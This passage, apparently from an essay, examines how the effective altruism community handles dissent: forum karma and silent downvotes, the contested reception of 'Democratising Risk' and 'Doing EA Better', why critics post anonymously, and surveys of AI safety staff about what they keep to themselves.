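Karma also matches people's later judgements only moderately well. Users compared old posts' karma with retrospective votes on which posts had been most valuable, and found correlations of about 0.36 on LessWrong and 0.47 on the EA Forum. Part of the gap may come from people copying each other. One EA Forum moderator described considering a post's current score before voting on it, so later votes aren't independent of earlier ones.

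No study seems to compare critical posts with uncritical ones of similar quality, or to measure how often users whose votes carry more weight change an outcome. Administrators could investigate the second question by recounting old votes at one point each and checking which comments would have stayed visible.

Silent downvotes are hard to interpret. One newcomer to the EA Forum argued that AI is already unsafe because it learns from unsafe humans. Readers downvoted the post within hours, and nobody commented. The newcomer, whose negative karma already limited them to one post every five days, concluded that the forum didn't welcome dissent. A commenter replied that every intellectual community ignores some arguments, often with good reason, and that this feels like dogmatism to the person ignored, whether or not it is. A one-line explanation from any of the voters would have helped.

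### The reception of "Democratising Risk"

The most serious penalties for dissent may come from outside the forum. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. In a forum post of the same title, Carla Zoe Cremer then described how people had treated her and Kemp.

The published paper was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers from the EA community disagreed respectfully and improved the arguments. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or tried to stop them from publishing. Cremer wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" because of the dispute. Some people privately thanked them and said they had reached the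 same conclusions, but asked them not to reveal this.

According to Cremer, the people who tried to stop the paper were often senior scholars who feared that it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer didn't know whether this fear was justified, and the funders who replied said it wasn't. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, apologised for what had happened and offered to help fund further critical work. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants, was also interested in paying for critiques. Another grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against the authors or their institutions, and a commenter from Open Philanthropy said that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp hadn't spoken for the organisation.

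If all this is accurate, the funders didn't need to threaten anyone, because the senior scholars were acting like Janis's mindguards, who keep unwelcome information from a leader without being asked. A funder can be sincerely open to criticism and still see little of it, because people who depend on its money discourage each other from speaking up. Public promises like these help a little, since critics can quote them later, but they can't reassure an applicant who is turned down without a full explanation.

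Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reviews. One said it covered too much, often asserted its points instead of arguing for them, and ignored obvious replies. This reader also argued that researchers who make bad criticisms should expect to lose funding, just as they would for other bad work. That is reasonable in principle, but the people judging a criticism may be its targets. The reader also asked what "tried to prevent" had meant in practice, and whether anybody had threatened to withdraw money. Cremer's post doesn't settle either question.

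### "Doing EA Better"

In January 2023, about ten people published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words, under the name ConcernedEAs. Most of them worked on existential risk. Each had reached most of the criticisms independently before learning in private conversations that others agreed. This is what one would expect in a group whose members take each other's silence for agreement with the prevailing view.

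The following month, ConcernedEAs published an extract, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, that distinguished shallow critiques from deep ones. Shallow critiques suggest technical adjustments in the community's own language, while deep ones challenge its basic methods, criticise powerful members or sound as if an outsider wrote them. The second category combines attacks on a group's assumptions with attacks on particular people's decisions, which Scott Alexander had separated. A community might welcome the former and resent the latter, in which case "deep" is too broad a label.

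ConcernedEAs gave the funding system as their main reason for anonymity. A few funders, whose staff often know each other socially, pay for most of the work, so one bad impression might end a career. They cited the contest entry about Sam Bankman-Fried and conflicts of interest, which was also written under a pseudonym for fear of career damage. They added that someone had posted a comment with more reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, then deleted it after heavy downvoting. This is only one comment, but it shows voting failing more clearly than any of the high-scoring critiques shows it working.

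Readers raised several objections:

- One asked for a good deep critique that EA had failed to consider properly. Another reader offered the Bankman-Fried essay, which the extract had already mentioned.
- Some suspected that the authors wanted EA to become more left-wing, and asked whether they would be equally keen for it to hear critics from the right.
- One argued that effective altruists might have rejected anti-capitalist critiques because the arguments were bad.
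- A reader with experience of charities and academia had found people there much quicker to take offence.

A long-standing member with unusual views on AI similarly wrote elsewhere that they had never lost a friend over those views and had several times reached the final round for jobs writing about AI. But they thought that critics who were famous or knew the community's jargon got a warmer reception.

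ConcernedEAs admitted that they could name few suppressed critiques, and explained that suppressed critiques don't get published. The explanation is logically sound, but it makes the claim of suppression very hard to test. Their post, *Doing EA Better*, scored 261 points, but this doesn't refute the claim, because they feared that funders would recognise them, not that readers would dislike the post.

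The critique also proposed dozens of reforms. One was to hire people with unorthodox views, so that organisations would have sincere objectors and rely less on loyal members to steelman the other side. Another was to give every forum user an equal vote within three months. Readers upvoted the critique, but more than two years later the forum had not adopted equal voting, and Howard was still asking whether it should.

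### What anonymity protects and what it costs

Critics often stayed anonymous even when the community offered them money. Three prize-winning accounts in the 2022 contest had names that showed they were anonymous. After the FTX scandal, so many people opened "burner" accounts, used for a few posts and then abandoned, that another user complained in *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*. The user thought that if the posters' fear was rational, the community should fix its cause, but that some of the comments amounted to "actual cowardice".

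Changing how grants work would lead only some critics to use their real names, because people hide their names for different reasons. One pseudonymous critic, who had advised members not to sleep around within the community, told ConcernedEAs that breaking up the big funders would not have changed the decision to use a pseudonym. The critic's subject was intimate and could have affected the standing of prominent people.

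Anonymous critics often have to leave out their best evidence. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* alleged that funding and romantic relationships had become entangled in EA, and said that its author had kept quiet about this for two years for fear of being blacklisted. The author said they had more than 20 anecdotes to support another criticism, but worried that the details would identify them. Readers had to trust the claims without being able to check the author's record. Experts who answer surveys anonymously face a similar problem. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, published in 2026, gave little weight to the opinions of anonymous AI safety experts.

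A pseudonym also makes it harder for a dissenter to benefit from being right. The person who warned about Bankman-Fried couldn't easily use that warning to get a job or grant without giving up the pseudonym. ConcernedEAs said they would probably stay anonymous until the community sent "costly signals" that deep criticism was safe. A funder could send such a signal by giving a long grant to someone who had criticised it by name.

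### What AI safety researchers hold back

These accounts come mainly from effective altruists who chose to write about the problem, and much less is known about ordinary staff in AI safety. In April 2026 the Institute for Classical Dialogue, in *Prestige Tax*, invited junior and mid-level staff at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research to take a four-minute anonymous survey about what they kept to themselves (technical disagreements, basic questions or complaints about the organisation), why they did so, and how much it mattered. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, has also invited company staff to take an anonymous survey. AIWI doesn't record their IP addresses, lets them skip any question, including where they work, and advises them not to answer on a work device.

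Neither group appears to have published results, so nobody can yet say how common self-censorship is in the field. The people who most fear exposure may be the least likely to answer, even with good safeguards. A laboratory could learn more by asking randomly chosen staff the same questions about its plans, with half answering by name and half anonymously. If the anonymous group reported many more doubts, the laboratory's leaders would know that staff were keeping some doubts out of meetings.
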